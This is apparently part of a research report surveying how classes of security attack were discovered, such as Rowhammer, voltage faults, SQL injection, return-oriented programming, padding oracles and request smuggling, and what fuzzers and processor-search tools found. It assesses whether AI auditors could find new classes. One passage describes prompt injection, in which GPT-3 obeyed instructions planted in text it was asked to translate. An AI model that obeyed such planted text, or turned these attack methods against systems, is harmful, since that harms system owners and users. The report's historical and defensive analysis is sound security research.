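*Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) describes an attack that used memory errors against software that contained no bug. Java, a widely used programming language, lets a computer run untrusted programs by first checking that they will not confuse one kind of data with another. Researchers had proved that the language's rules were sound, but the proofs assumed that the computer carries out its instructions correctly.

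Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed the check but filled memory so that almost any flipped bit would cause the forbidden confusion. About 70% of single-bit errors in the program's data let the program take over the virtual machine, the software meant to contain it. To produce real errors, they heated a computer's memory chips to about 100°C with a 50-watt lamp. They drew on research into cosmic rays and got advice from a radiation specialist at Boeing.

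### Rowhammer

The lamp attack needed someone next to the computer, or a lucky cosmic ray. Rowhammer let an ordinary program cause the errors itself.

A computer's main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. Cells are arranged in rows, and reading from a row switches the voltage on the wire that runs along it. If a program switches the voltage often enough, cells in nearby rows leak faster and some lose their data before the next refresh.

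Memory makers had known since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, that cells could disturb each other. They improved the isolation between cells and tested chips before selling them. By 2012 Intel was filing patent applications that mentioned "row hammer". But little data was public until Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, tested 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers and found errors in 110. Every tested module from 2012 or 2013 was vulnerable, and as few as 139,000 accesses could flip a bit.

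Mutlu (2023) writes in *Retrospective* that his group came to this work while studying what goes wrong as memory cells shrink. They had built test equipment that controlled exactly when each row was opened. They were also studying flash memory, the kind used in memory cards, where reading was already known to disturb nearby data, and this led them to ask how common the problem was in DRAM. Mutlu and three students spent the summer of 2012 at Intel working on the equipment. One conference rejected the resulting paper, and two of the six reviewers at the next opposed it.

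Kim and colleagues showed that an unprivileged program could flip bits on Intel and AMD machines. They wrote that someone could probably develop this into an attack that took control of a computer, but left that for later research. According to the Black Hat talk summary *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015), most people still considered Rowhammer a reliability issue, apparently because the errors seemed too unpredictable to exploit.

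Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's Project Zero, settled the question by building two working attacks. One relied on the tables in which the operating system records what memory each program may use. A flipped bit in the right place gave the attacking program access to one of these tables, and from there to all of the machine's memory. The errors were repeatable, which made them easier to exploit than random ones. Seaborn and Dullien cited the 2003 lamp attack as evidence that security researchers already knew flipped bits were dangerous.

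They saw bit flips on 15 of 29 laptops, but warned that the sample was not representative and that a machine without flips might still be vulnerable. On one laptop, flips appeared within five minutes. After a firmware update they seemed to stop, but some appeared after almost 40 minutes of testing.

Rowhammer meets the test for a new class of vulnerability. Software had assumed that reading one piece of memory cannot change another. Products from all three manufacturers violated that assumption, and the usual protections between programs did not help. Different groups found the physical effect, measured it and built the working attack. Kim and colleagues published their warning less than a year before the attack.

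Memory makers added circuits to defend against Rowhammer by refreshing threatened rows, and they advertised newer chips as free of the problem. Mutlu and others got past those circuits in 2020, and researchers have since automated the search for access patterns that defeat them.

In 2025 Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto extended Rowhammer to graphics memory with an attack named GPUHammer. To flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor, they had to work out how the processor arranges its memory and how to access it quickly enough. A single flip in an image-recognition model reduced its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. GPUHammer is a new technique rather than a new class of attack, because it depends on the same broken assumption as Rowhammer, and Nvidia could recommend an existing defence, error-correcting memory.

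### Faults through voltage and clock speed

Processors save energy by lowering their voltage and clock speed when their workload is light, and software controls these settings. Engineers have long known that a processor produces errors if it runs too fast for its voltage. Normally, anyone with permission to change the settings already controls the machine and gains nothing by making it malfunction.

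That changed when chip makers began offering protected areas that are supposed to keep secrets even from the operating system. In 2017 Adrian Tang, Simha Sethumadhavan and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University presented CLKSCREW, an attack on the protected area of an Android phone. They used software to push the processor beyond its safe limits, causing errors in computations inside the protected area. They recovered a secret key through differential fault analysis and got the phone to accept code without a valid signature.

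In 2019, Plundervolt did something similar to Intel's protected areas by lowering the voltage. The team, from Birmingham, Leuven and Graz, included Daniel Gruss, who helped discover Meltdown. They used the 1996 attack to recover an RSA key. Two other groups independently found the same weakness that year and named their attacks V0LTpwn and VoltJockey. Intel's fix let a computer's firmware lock the voltage control.

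These attacks are best classed as new techniques. Pay-TV hackers had already used clock and power glitches, and Rowhammer had shown that software can cause hardware faults. But the attacks could reasonably be called a new class, because they affected chips from different designers, and the memory checks that protected Intel's secure areas from Rowhammer did not catch errors inside the processor.

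### What an auditor would have needed

The gap between knowing about a defect and recognising it as an attack was often long:

| Effect | Known as a defect | Shown to be useful to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation flips bits in memory | 1978 | 1996 in theory, 2003 in an experiment with heat |
| Light disturbs transistors | mid-1960s | 2002 |
| Reading memory disturbs nearby cells | early 1970s in general, by 2012 as Rowhammer | 2014–2015 |
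| Processors make errors at unsafe voltages or speeds | long before 1996 | by 1996 with physical access, 2017 through software |

The dates make people look slower to discover these attacks than they were. Rowhammer was mainly a problem in recent, densely packed chips, so an attacker in 1990 would have had little to exploit. The voltage attacks on protected areas had no target until those areas existed.

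An AI auditor that reads only source code would have no physical measurements. Rowhammer does not appear in a program's code, and even the make of the hardware may not show whether a machine is vulnerable. Seaborn and Dullien tested six laptops of the same model and year, with memory from the same manufacturer, and found bit flips on two of them.

*Knowledge from another field* should be a strength of language models, which are trained on text about radiation, flash memory and cryptography. But knowing both fields does not guarantee that someone will connect them. May explained Intel's memory errors in 1978 and helped found the cypherpunks, an online community devoted to cryptography, in 1992, yet other people announced the RSA attack in 1996. A model's training data would also have lacked whatever the pay-TV hackers kept to themselves.

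A source-code auditor could adopt a *changed threat model*, but would probably need a reason to. Reading code usually means working out what it does on a machine that follows instructions correctly, and Govindavajhala and Appel's attack depends on that assumption being false. If someone told the auditor to assume that any intermediate value might be wrong, it could notice that an RSA program releases signatures without checking them. It could then derive the 1996 attack with pencil and paper, as Boneh and colleagues did.

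An LLM agent that can run programs on real machines is better placed to discover these attacks. Seaborn and Dullien's survey needed only laptops and a test program, and software alone can change a processor's voltage if it has sufficient privileges. The optical attack would still require someone to open the chip and set up the flash.

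## How software and web attack classes were discovered, and what the discoveries share

Some of the hardware attacks took a specialist with a lamp, a microscope or a memory tester to discover. Software and web attacks rarely require more than a computer, yet people overlooked some of them for years.

### SQL injection

Jeff Forristal, writing as rain.forest.puppy (1998), gave the first public account of SQL injection in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. Websites look things up by sending commands to a database in a language called SQL, and many built each command by pasting a visitor's text into a template. If the text contained SQL, the database would run that too. Programmers had assumed that whatever a visitor typed would be treated only as data.

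Forristal was writing about how to hack Windows servers when he noticed that Microsoft's database accepted a second command added to the first, according to Kerner in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* A colleague reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. Forristal and his colleague had tested only one product, on sale since 1996, and Forristal asked readers whether databases from Oracle and Informix had the same weakness. Attackers were already using a similar technique, slipping operating-system commands into web forms, and the American response team CERT had warned programmers about it in 1997.

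In the same article, Forristal noted that a program that fetches web pages for visitors could also fetch pages meant only for the server's own use. He found this interesting in theory and invited others to look into it. Researchers now call this attack server-side request forgery and were still publishing new techniques for it in 2025.

### Format-string flaws

C programs print messages from a template with placeholders, which a library function fills with values the program supplies. Programmers often used an outsider's text as the template. This is harmless unless the text contains placeholders, in which case the function looks for values the program never supplied and can reveal whatever is in memory. One placeholder even makes the function write to memory.

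The assumption that this was safe goes back to the 1970s, and people saw it fail long before they saw an attack. Cousins (1989), in *A tiny bug in Csh which could be quite painful*, reported that certain input made a Unix command interpreter print an enormous number of spaces or crash. He correctly suspected that the program was using an error message as a template. He credited researchers in Madison, Wisconsin, probably the group that included Miller, Fredriksen and So. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* reports that this group crashed at least a quarter of the utility programs on every version of Unix they tested.

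Ten years passed before anyone published an attack. On 17 September 1999 Twillman (1999), in *proftpd 1.2.0pre6 patch*, released a fix for a file-transfer server but held back the exploit to give people time to install the fix. Working exploits for another server followed in mid-2000 and showed how serious the problem was. That July lamagra, a contributor to the Bugtraq mailing list, reported a second format-string flaw in the same file that Twillman had patched, so the first evidently had not led to a thorough search for others.

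Buffer overflows had a similar history. In a message quoted by McVoy (2022), Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs recalled that Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of Unix, once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the system's main folder. Many crashed, but nobody was surprised and nobody fixed them.

### Return-oriented programming

Attackers who exploited a buffer overflow used to place code in a program's memory and make the processor run it. By the mid-2000s, several operating systems could prevent this by ensuring that no part of memory was both writable and executable. Attackers could still redirect a program to code it already contained, usually functions in the standard C library, as the programmer Solar Designer had suggested in 1997. Defenders tolerated this because it seemed to let attackers only call library functions one after another, and maintainers could remove the most dangerous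 functions.

Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that attackers could carry out any computation they liked by chaining together fragments of two or three instructions, without using whole functions. Many of the fragments were instructions that no compiler had put there. Shacham compares code for Intel-type processors to English printed without spaces, where a reader who starts at a different letter can find "head" inside "the address". A program he wrote found thousands of such sequences in one version of the C library.

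The method disproved the assumption that attackers who cannot add code cannot run a program of their own. Shacham acknowledged that Sebastian Krahmer had already chained code fragments in a more limited way. Shacham expected processors whose instructions all have the same length to have no unintended instructions. Even so, he and his colleagues later got the method working on SPARC, a processor of that kind, according to *Return-Oriented Programming*. The method is a technique rather than a vulnerability class, because the attacker first needs a flaw such as a buffer overflow, but it greatly weakened a defence that many systems relied on.

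### Padding oracles

Many ciphers encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, so the sender fills the last block with padding in a set pattern. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the pattern and may report an error if it is wrong. In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that these error reports can be enough to decrypt a message without the key. The attacker sends altered copies of an intercepted message and notes which ones pass the check. Recovering one byte takes about 128 attempts on average, or about 1,000 for an eight-byte block. Cryptographers call such a receiver a padding oracle because its responses reveal whether the padding is valid. This is a different sense of "oracle" from the auditor's test.

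The mistake was to assume that an error message reveals nothing useful to an attacker. The padding scheme Vaudenay analysed had been in a published specification since 1996. Daniel Bleichenbacher had already exploited the same assumption in 1998, against RSA encryption, and Vaudenay wrote that his paper extended this kind of attack to ciphers in which both sides share a key. Vaudenay's attack is therefore a new technique within Bleichenbacher's class.

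Vaudenay's analysis was mathematical. It also broke a proposed encryption mode that had a security proof, because the proof did not consider an attacker who learns from errors. He thought the attack was less practical against TLS, the encryption that protects websites, because the server ends the session after one bad message. In February 2003, the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, warned of a version of the attack that relied on the timing of the server's replies. Ramzan (2003), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, noted that two other researchers had meanwhile extended Vaudenay's attack to other kinds of padding.

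### HTTP request smuggling

A large website usually runs on a chain of machines. The front one, perhaps a cache or a firewall, passes requests from many visitors over a shared connection to a server behind it, and both machines must determine where each request ends. Linhart, Klein and colleagues (2005) found in *HTTP Request Smuggling* that the two machines could get different results, for instance when a request stated its length twice. The server could then process the last part of one request as the start of another. An attacker could use this to slip a request past a firewall or to send one with another visitor's credentials.

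Two products from the same SunONE family handled a request with two stated lengths in opposite ways. Linhart and colleagues, who worked with the security company Watchfire, listed more than 20 vulnerable pairs of products. The version of HTTP that made the attack possible was then about eight years old. The researchers cited three earlier papers that used similar techniques, including one by Klein and one by rain.forest.puppy on evading intrusion detectors. They wrote that the only complete solution would be for every device to read requests in exactly the same strict way, which they did not expect to happen soon.

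Little happened in HTTP request smuggling research for almost a decade, according to *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020* (Klein, 2020). James Kettle, research director at the web security company PortSwigger, revived the subject in 2019. In *HTTP Desync Attacks*, he says researchers had mostly ignored it because of its reputation for being difficult and harming bystanders, while websites grew more exposed. He found many small quirks in how servers read requests, each dangerous only when one of the two machines handling a request had it and the other did not. He compromised PayPal's login page and earned over $70,000 in rewards from companies whose sites he tested.

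Fixes followed, but Kettle (2025) argues in *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* that they only made the problem "look solved". Many sites accept requests in a newer protocol that avoids the ambiguity, then translate them into the old one internally.

### Dependency confusion and prompt injection

Programmers build software from components that their tools download automatically, some from public registries and some from a company's private store. In 2020 the researcher Alex Birsan saw a PayPal file that listed components that were not on the public registry. He wondered what would happen if a stranger registered those names there, and found that some tools would download the stranger's copy instead of the company's. He tested this with harmless packages that notified him when a computer installed them. By February 2021 they had reached more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

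The tools relied on a component's name alone to identify where it came from, and had probably done so for about a decade. Birsan's attack resembled the older trick of registering misspellings of popular component names, but it did not depend on a typing mistake. One form of the behaviour, in Python's standard installer, was already public in a 2020 CVE record, with a note that it was intended.

In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. Riley Goodside had posted examples of the language model GPT-3 obeying instructions in text that it was supposed to translate, and a security company, Preamble, had privately reported the problem to OpenAI that May. GPT-3 had by then been available to outside developers for about two years. The attack broke the assumption that a model would treat the text it was processing only as material to work on. The name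 describes the flaw well, but it may lead people to expect a cure, because the usual remedies for injection flaws are of little use here.

### How many new web techniques appear each year

PortSwigger's annual list of new web hacking techniques gives a rough idea of how much novelty people produce. The security community nominates research and votes for 15 finalists, and a panel of five picks the top ten. Kettle's *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025* reports 63 nominations, close to the numbers for 2022 and 2023. Kettle's *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024* reports an unusually high 121 nominations, of which 103 remained after he removed those that were out of scope, from another year or not innovative.

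Judging mainly by Kettle's descriptions, nine of the 2025 top ten extend older ideas. The winner adapted methods from SQL injection to attack the templates that websites use to build pages. The second-place entry generalized a niche way of leaking data from databases. Two entries are new ways for one website to learn what a visitor's browser receives from another. The other five cover cache poisoning, character conversion, request forgery, old flaws in a newer protocol, and programs that interpret the same input differently, as in request smuggling. The tenth, SOAPwn, began with a single flaw in a Microsoft component that Microsoft refused to fix. It led to attacks on several products, but they all shared that component, so SOAPwn fails the independence condition for a new class.

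So the 2025 top ten contains no clear new class, though new classes do appear on the web. Kettle cites Web Cache Deception, which came second in the 2017 list, as an entirely new class. The nominations also show how rare new techniques are. If 25,000 vulnerabilities are disclosed in a year, as in the early 2020s, 63 nominations amount to about one for every 400 vulnerabilities. The comparison is loose because the nominations cover only the web and depend on what people remember to nominate.

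### The historical discoveries compared

The table gives one main trigger for each discovery. An *anomaly* is behaviour that looked odd, an *analogy* applies a known attack to a new setting, a *theory* is reasoning about what ought to be possible, and a *defence* is a protection that someone set out to get around. Several discoveries had more than one trigger, so the labels are a matter of judgement.

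| Discovery | Trigger | Prior art | Equipment | How the discoverers confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and power attacks, 1996–1999 | Theory | Covert channels | A clock; power-measuring equipment | Measured real software and chips |
| Faults in RSA, 1996 | Theory | Chip errors, pay-TV glitches | None | Mathematics |
| Differential fault analysis, 1996 | Analogy | RSA faults, differential cryptanalysis | A PC | Simulated the faults |
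| SQL injection, 1998 | Anomaly | Command injection through web forms | A PC and a database | Ran added commands |
| Format strings, 1999–2000 | Anomaly | A bug report from 1989 | A PC | Wrote working exploits |
| Padding oracles, 2002 | Analogy | Bleichenbacher's RSA attack | None | Mathematics |
| Faults caused by light, 2002 | Analogy | Laser tests of chips | A microscope and a camera flash | Set chosen bits |
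| Memory errors against Java, 2003 | Theory | Cosmic-ray research | A PC and a lamp | Took over the virtual machine |
| Cache attacks on ciphers, 2003–2006 | Analogy | Timing attacks | A PC | Recovered keys |
| Request smuggling, 2005 | Analogy | Tricks for evading web filters | Many web servers and proxies | Tested pairs of products |
| Return-oriented programming, 2007 | Defence | Reuse of library functions | A PC | Built an attack from one library |
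| Rowhammer, 2014–2015 | Anomaly | Disturbance between memory cells | A memory tester, then laptops | Flipped bits, then took control |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018 | Theory | Cache attacks, timed forbidden reads | A PC | Read protected memory |
| Voltage and clock attacks, 2017–2019 | Analogy | Pay-TV glitches | A phone or PC | Recovered keys |
| Dependency confusion, 2021 | Anomaly | Misspelt component names | A PC and public accounts | Received reports from companies |
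| Prompt injection, 2022 | Anomaly | SQL injection | Access to a language model | Got models to obey planted text |
| TONTOU, 2026 | Defence | Earlier Spectre attacks | Four computers | Read kernel memory |

Most of the discoveries by analogy were techniques, including differential fault analysis, the light and voltage attacks, and padding oracles. Both attempts to get around a defence also produced techniques. Most of the clearer new classes, such as Rowhammer and the RSA fault attack, started from an anomaly or a theory. This pattern follows partly from the definitions, since an analogy with a known attack usually reuses the assumption that attack broke. It also depends on how broadly the assumption is stated. SQL injection, format strings and prompt injection all turn an outsider's text into instructions, so if that counts as one broken assumption, at most one of the three is a new class.

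### Recombination

Every discovery in the table builds on recognisable earlier work, which seems to favour AI because language models are trained on such a wide range of text. The judges of the 2024 list admired a technique that applied ideas from memory corruption to web databases, and one said that great progress often happens where fields meet. A model also has no reason to avoid a topic because of its reputation. In *So you want to be a web security researcher?*, Kettle thinks the only plausible explanation for his success with a technique from 2005 is that other hackers had avoided it.

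But the prior-art column is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who knows how a discovery turned out can find earlier work that resembles it, and researchers have to cite earlier work in any case. The column also omits the combinations that led nowhere. A thousand known ideas form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them presumably useless.

Recombination therefore helps an AI auditor only if it can choose promising combinations or test them with little effort. Testing looks feasible for most of the discoveries in the table, since 13 of the 17 needed no special hardware and most had a plain sign of success, such as a recovered key. If a test took one hour, 1,000 agents could test all 499,500 pairs in about three weeks. Real tests are often slower and can mislead, as Fogh's did with Meltdown. An auditor may also lack access to the systems it needs. In 2020,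 Klein found requests that made one device behave strangely, but had no second device that would turn the behaviour into an attack.

### Noticing that an oddity matters

In other cases, people already had the relevant facts. As with the hardware faults, the hard part seems to have been realising that something familiar was dangerous. Cousins described the format-string fault accurately in 1989, but the attacks came ten years later. Microsoft knew about the extra database commands and saw no problem with them. The maintainers of Python's installer thought the way it chose components was intended.

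This could be harder for a language model, because it learns a field's opinions along with its facts. Programmers in the early 1990s wrote that such crashes were a nuisance, and a model trained on their writing might well have reproduced that judgment. Experts also dismiss flaws that turn out to be exploitable. Kettle once guessed that one form of request smuggling might exist but decided that nobody could exploit it. Other researchers later found it on thousands of websites hosted by Google Cloud.

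Kettle thinks the core skill is recognising small hints and pursuing them. He treats anything that makes him think "this makes no sense" as a lead, but admits that he can't quite explain how to recognise and pursue hints. In 2026 he ran an experiment to see whether AI could find new techniques. One of his own discoveries took three hints. In 2011 someone on a forum pointed out to him that a popular web framework took its own address from the visitor's request. Later he found an unsafe password-reset link in a different program, and the faulty repair of that link led him back to the first hint. Many other sites had the same flaw. An agent that began every audit afresh would have lost the first hint unless it kept notes.

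Some oddities turn up through routine work. Searchlight Cyber's *Novel SSRF Technique Involving HTTP Redirect Loops* (2025) describes the third-placed technique of 2025, which makes a server reveal pages that it fetched but would normally keep hidden. The researchers found it by varying the responses they sent to a piece of business software, before their code-analysis tool had finished loading the program, and they could not fully explain why it worked. An LLM agent could easily try the same variations, and it would have had little trouble recognising success because the hidden page appeared in full. Success would have been much harder to recognise with the 1989 bug, which showed only a screenful of spaces or a crash.

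An operator could tell an agent to treat every oddity as a possible attack. That would correct for the field's complacency, but large programs behave oddly in many harmless ways, and the agent would have to investigate each one far enough to rule it out. Ritchie's long line crashed many programs in a single demonstration.

### Unrecorded failures

All 17 cases in the table ended in a discovery, so the table cannot show how often a promising anomaly or analogy fails to lead to one. The triggers also come mostly from accounts that people wrote afterwards, when they knew which clue had mattered. The table mostly leaves out people who found an attack and kept it secret, as the pay-TV hackers did for a time.

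Kettle's *How I choose a security research topic* is one of the few accounts that include failures. He tried two other ideas before a successful project on race conditions, which are flaws that depend on the exact timing of requests. He dropped the first after building a test website and finding the attack unrealistic. The second took six weeks and also failed. The third produced a serious new vulnerability in less than a week, helped by tools left over from the second.

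That is a success rate of one in three for an experienced specialist choosing his own topics, and nobody knows the rate for researchers in general. Without that general rate, it is easy to judge AI too harshly, because experimenters can log every failed idea from an AI agent, while the record of human research consists almost entirely of ideas that worked.

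## What fuzzers and other automated search tools have found

Automated tools were finding flaws decades before language models could read code, and their users can often say how many tests they ran as well as what they found. Miller and colleagues describe how one of the earliest began during a storm in the late 1980s. A member of their group had logged in to a Unix computer from home, and rain on the phone line kept producing stray characters, some of which crashed programs that everyone assumed were reliable.

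The group wrote a program called *fuzz*, which produces streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 utility programs on different versions of Unix. On the six systems they tested most thoroughly, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. They counted any other outcome as a success, even if the program's output was nonsense.

This oracle was crude, but it caught important flaws. One bug came from the same programming practice as a hole that the 1988 Internet worm had exploited. The tests also crashed the command interpreter csh, probably through the format-string fault that Cousins reported. But the oracle recorded only the crash, and apparently nobody asked what else an attacker could do with the fault.

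About thirty years later, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* repeated the experiment on newer systems. Random input crashed or hung 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS, a failure rate of 12% to 19%. Even the simplest kind of search was still finding instances, including some errors that had been in the code for many years.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing and OSS-Fuzz

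A program that expects, say, a valid image usually rejects random characters at once. Böck, in *Improving Security with Fuzzing and Sanitizers*, lists three alternatives: adding random errors to valid input, building a fuzzer for one particular format, or using a fuzzer that detects which inputs trigger new paths through the code. The third kind, called a coverage-guided fuzzer, keeps each input that reaches new code and changes it further, so it gradually gets deeper into the program without anyone having to describe the format.

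In 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs coverage-guided fuzzers on open-source software. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day for 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, the service covered 1,000 projects, and its reports had led to fixes for more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

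Roughly one new CWE entry is added for every 3,300 vulnerabilities, so 13,000 findings would include about four new entries if they were as original as those of the whole human field. But OSS-Fuzz is a poor place to look for new entries because it counts only bugs that crash the program, hang it or trip a check written for a particular kind of error. Nearly everything it counts should therefore be an instance of a known class.

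Google has widened the checks over time. In December 2021, only days after Log4Shell became public, it published a post on improving the service to catch this serious flaw in a widely used Java logging library. People learned about the flaw first and then taught the tool to look for similar ones. In September 2022, Google published another post, on fuzzing "beyond memory corruption".

By 2016, machines could also find and repair flaws without human help, at least in a contest. That August, seven of them competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA. They had to find flaws in programs written for the event, prove that the flaws were real, and patch them. Rapid7's *Why the Robot Hackers Aren't Here (Yet)* describes the approach as fuzzing combined with other methods, including *symbolic execution*, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves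 for a value that makes the program run a chosen part of the code. The organisers had planted flaws of known kinds, so success meant finding new instances of known classes.

### Heartbleed and flaws that cause no crash

Vumetric's *Google urges open source community to fuzz test code* (2022) says Google launched OSS-Fuzz in response to Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library disclosed in April 2014. The web encryption protocol TLS lets one computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message for the other to send back. The message states its own length, and OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. In an example from ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*, a client sends the word "bird" but asks for 500 characters back. The server fills the difference with data from its memory, which may include passwords and encryption keys.

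The server sent a reply of the requested length and kept running, so a fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have recorded a normal exchange.

The Heartbleed flaw dated from an update two years earlier. Neel Mehta of Google found it by reading the code. Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014) quotes a description of his review as "laborious". A Finnish team at Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Diary of a Heartbleed* credits the company's fuzzing tool, Defensics, with a part in that discovery. Fuzzers could therefore detect Heartbleed, depending on what they checked.

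Böck (2015) demonstrated this a year later in *How Heartbleed could've been found*. He combined american fuzzy lop, a free coverage-guided fuzzer, with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks that stop a program as soon as it reads or writes outside its allocated memory. These checks turned the silent leak into a crash. The setup used no specific knowledge of the bug and, according to Wheeler (2015), needed only six hours of running time.

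Böck knew that the old version of OpenSSL contained something worth finding, which made it easier to persist for six hours. Still, the result embarrassed the field. Michal Zalewski, who had written american fuzzy lop, asked on a mailing list why nobody had done this earlier and whether it had been too counterintuitive to set up (mz, 2015).

Heartbleed was a new instance of a well-known class of error, reading past the end of a block of memory. AddressSanitizer could expose it because the tool's designers knew what an illegal read looks like. It is much harder to write a sanitizer for a class that nobody has thought of.

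Comparing two programs requires less of the tester. The Fuzzing Project gave the same numbers to two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and libgcrypt, and made the test crash whenever their answers differed. This exposed an error in the OpenSSL function for RSA's central calculation. The bug was another instance of a known class, since Boneh and colleagues had already shown that one wrong answer in this calculation can be enough to reveal a key.

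### A scanner for unknown kinds of web flaw

James Kettle of PortSwigger tried a more open-ended version of the same idea in a web scanner released in 2016. An ordinary web scanner sends inputs that should trigger known flaws and looks for the known symptoms. Kettle's scanner sends inputs that differ slightly from one another and looks for suspicious differences between the responses. If a site consistently responds differently to two apparently harmless inputs, it must be processing them somehow, and that processing may be dangerous even if it doesn't match any named type of flaw. Kettle's speaker profile for the Black Hat security conference describes this line of work as detecting "unknown classes of vulnerabilities".

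The scanner automated part of what Kettle does himself when he treats anything that makes no sense as a lead. It did not have to recognise a particular attack, so in principle it could flag the first example of a new class. But a difference between two responses doesn't prove that a security guarantee was violated, so a person still had to work out what the site was doing, whether an attacker could benefit, and whether other sites did the same. The scanner could also detect only differences that showed up in a response, and many of those have harmless causes. A new class found with its help would therefore have owed a lot to whoever investigated the differences it flagged.

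### Five tools that search processors

Whether a search can find a new class is easier to judge for processors, because the best-known classes are recent and the signs of success are clear. Chip makers document what each instruction does but say little about how the processor carries it out, so outside researchers run huge numbers of short instruction sequences and watch for leaks or errors. Even so, people found most transient-execution attacks by hand, as Daniel Weber and colleagues at CISPA, a German security research centre, write in *TREVEX* (2026). They add that some earlier automated approaches look only for variants of known attacks.

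Five earlier tools differ a good deal in how much they take for granted:

| Tool | What it varied | Oracle | What it found | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transynther, 2020 | Versions of Meltdown-type attacks | Data leaks to the attacker | Medusa, a leak from a buffer in Intel processors | Technique |
| ABSynthe, 2020 | Instructions that a spying program runs while sharing a processor core with its victim | Slowdowns that follow the victim's secret | Side channels that reveal cryptographic keys | Techniques |
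| Osiris, 2021 | Combinations of three instructions | A difference in timing | Previously undescribed side channels | Techniques |
| Blacksmith, 2022 | The rhythm of repeated memory accesses | A flipped bit | Patterns that get past Rowhammer defences | Technique |
| Revizor, from 2022 | Random short programs and their data | A leak that a written model does not allow | New leaks during discarded work | Techniques |

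Transynther and Blacksmith each started from a known attack and searched for similar ones. Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) explain in *µRL* that Transynther found Medusa because mildly randomising Meltdown variants was enough to reach it. Blacksmith caused bit flips on all 40 memory modules its designers tested, despite the manufacturers' defences. It added little to the understanding of why bits flip, but it defeated a protection that customers were relying on.

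Osiris started from a weaker assumption, known since Lampson and independent of Spectre, that time can carry information. It puts part of the processor into a known state, runs an instruction that may disturb that state, and then times another instruction to see whether anything changed. One of the leaks it found ran through the processor's random-number generator, which few people would have suspected. ABSynthe similarly looked for places where two programs sharing a core slow each other down. Both tools found new ways for information to leak from a computation, but these leaks broke the same assumption as the earlier cache attacks.

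### Revizor and the written model

Revizor, developed by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, comes closest to searching for unknown kinds of vulnerability. The tester first writes a *leakage model*, a precise statement of what the processor is allowed to leak. For instance, the model might allow an observer to learn which memory addresses a program officially reads. Revizor then generates a random program and runs it on different inputs that, under the model, an observer should not be able to tell apart. If the cache looks different afterwards, the processor has leaked something the model does not allow.

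The tool does not need anyone to describe an attack. The tester can also add known leaks to the model as they turn up, so that the tool reports only unexplained ones. Excluding known flaws is unusual, since most security tools have a list of them to look for.

Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues wrote in *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) that automated tools for testing processors had so far been too slow to discover new classes of leakage. They made the testing up to 100 times faster and searched Intel and AMD processors much more deeply. They found two previously unknown types of leak, one involving division and the other the comparison of strings of data.

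*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) extended the method to leaks across security boundaries, such as those between a program and the operating system or between two virtual machines. Testers also had to specify which side was hostile and which needed protection. The search found four new leaks. AMD investigated the findings and, as a result, disclosed a group of flaws it named transient scheduler attacks.

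Oleksenko and colleagues use "class" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a kind of leakage. All of these leaks exploit the same false assumption that Spectre and Meltdown had exploited earlier, so they count as techniques, or as instances if only one maker's chips leak. Revizor can report any violation of its model, whatever the cause, but the model doesn't cover power consumption, flipped bits or anything else Revizor doesn't measure.

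### Reinforcement learning on Intel processors

Few randomly generated instruction sequences do anything interesting, so Tol and colleagues tried to improve on random generation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. Their agent built sequences of up to ten instructions, one at a time. On the older of two Intel processors, it had 12,598 instructions to choose from, which allows about 10⁴¹ sequences of ten, far too many to test.

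A simplified version of the reward is

reward = (wasted work + leaked bytes) ÷ number of instructions.

"Wasted work" measures how much work the processor started and then discarded, according to its performance counters. "Leaked bytes" counts how many bytes of a planted message the discarded work left in the cache. Dividing by a sequence's length favours short sequences, which are easier for people to understand. The reward could reach at most 100 if nothing leaked and 500 if something did. A sequence that caused an error in the counter tests scored −10.

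The wasted-work term gives the agent feedback before it finds any leaks. If only leaks were rewarded, the agent would get almost no feedback, and even with the term, Tol and colleagues list sparse rewards among their difficulties. The term also steers the agent toward discarded work. The designers included it because attacks since 2018 had shown that secrets leak through such work.

Over 27 days of data collection on one processor and 20 on the other, the agent's average reward rose. The researchers then analysed the highest-scoring sequences by hand and identified what they call eight new classes of transient-execution mechanism, which are ways to make the processor wrongly execute instructions ahead of time. One involves an instruction that Intel describes as forcing earlier work to finish first.

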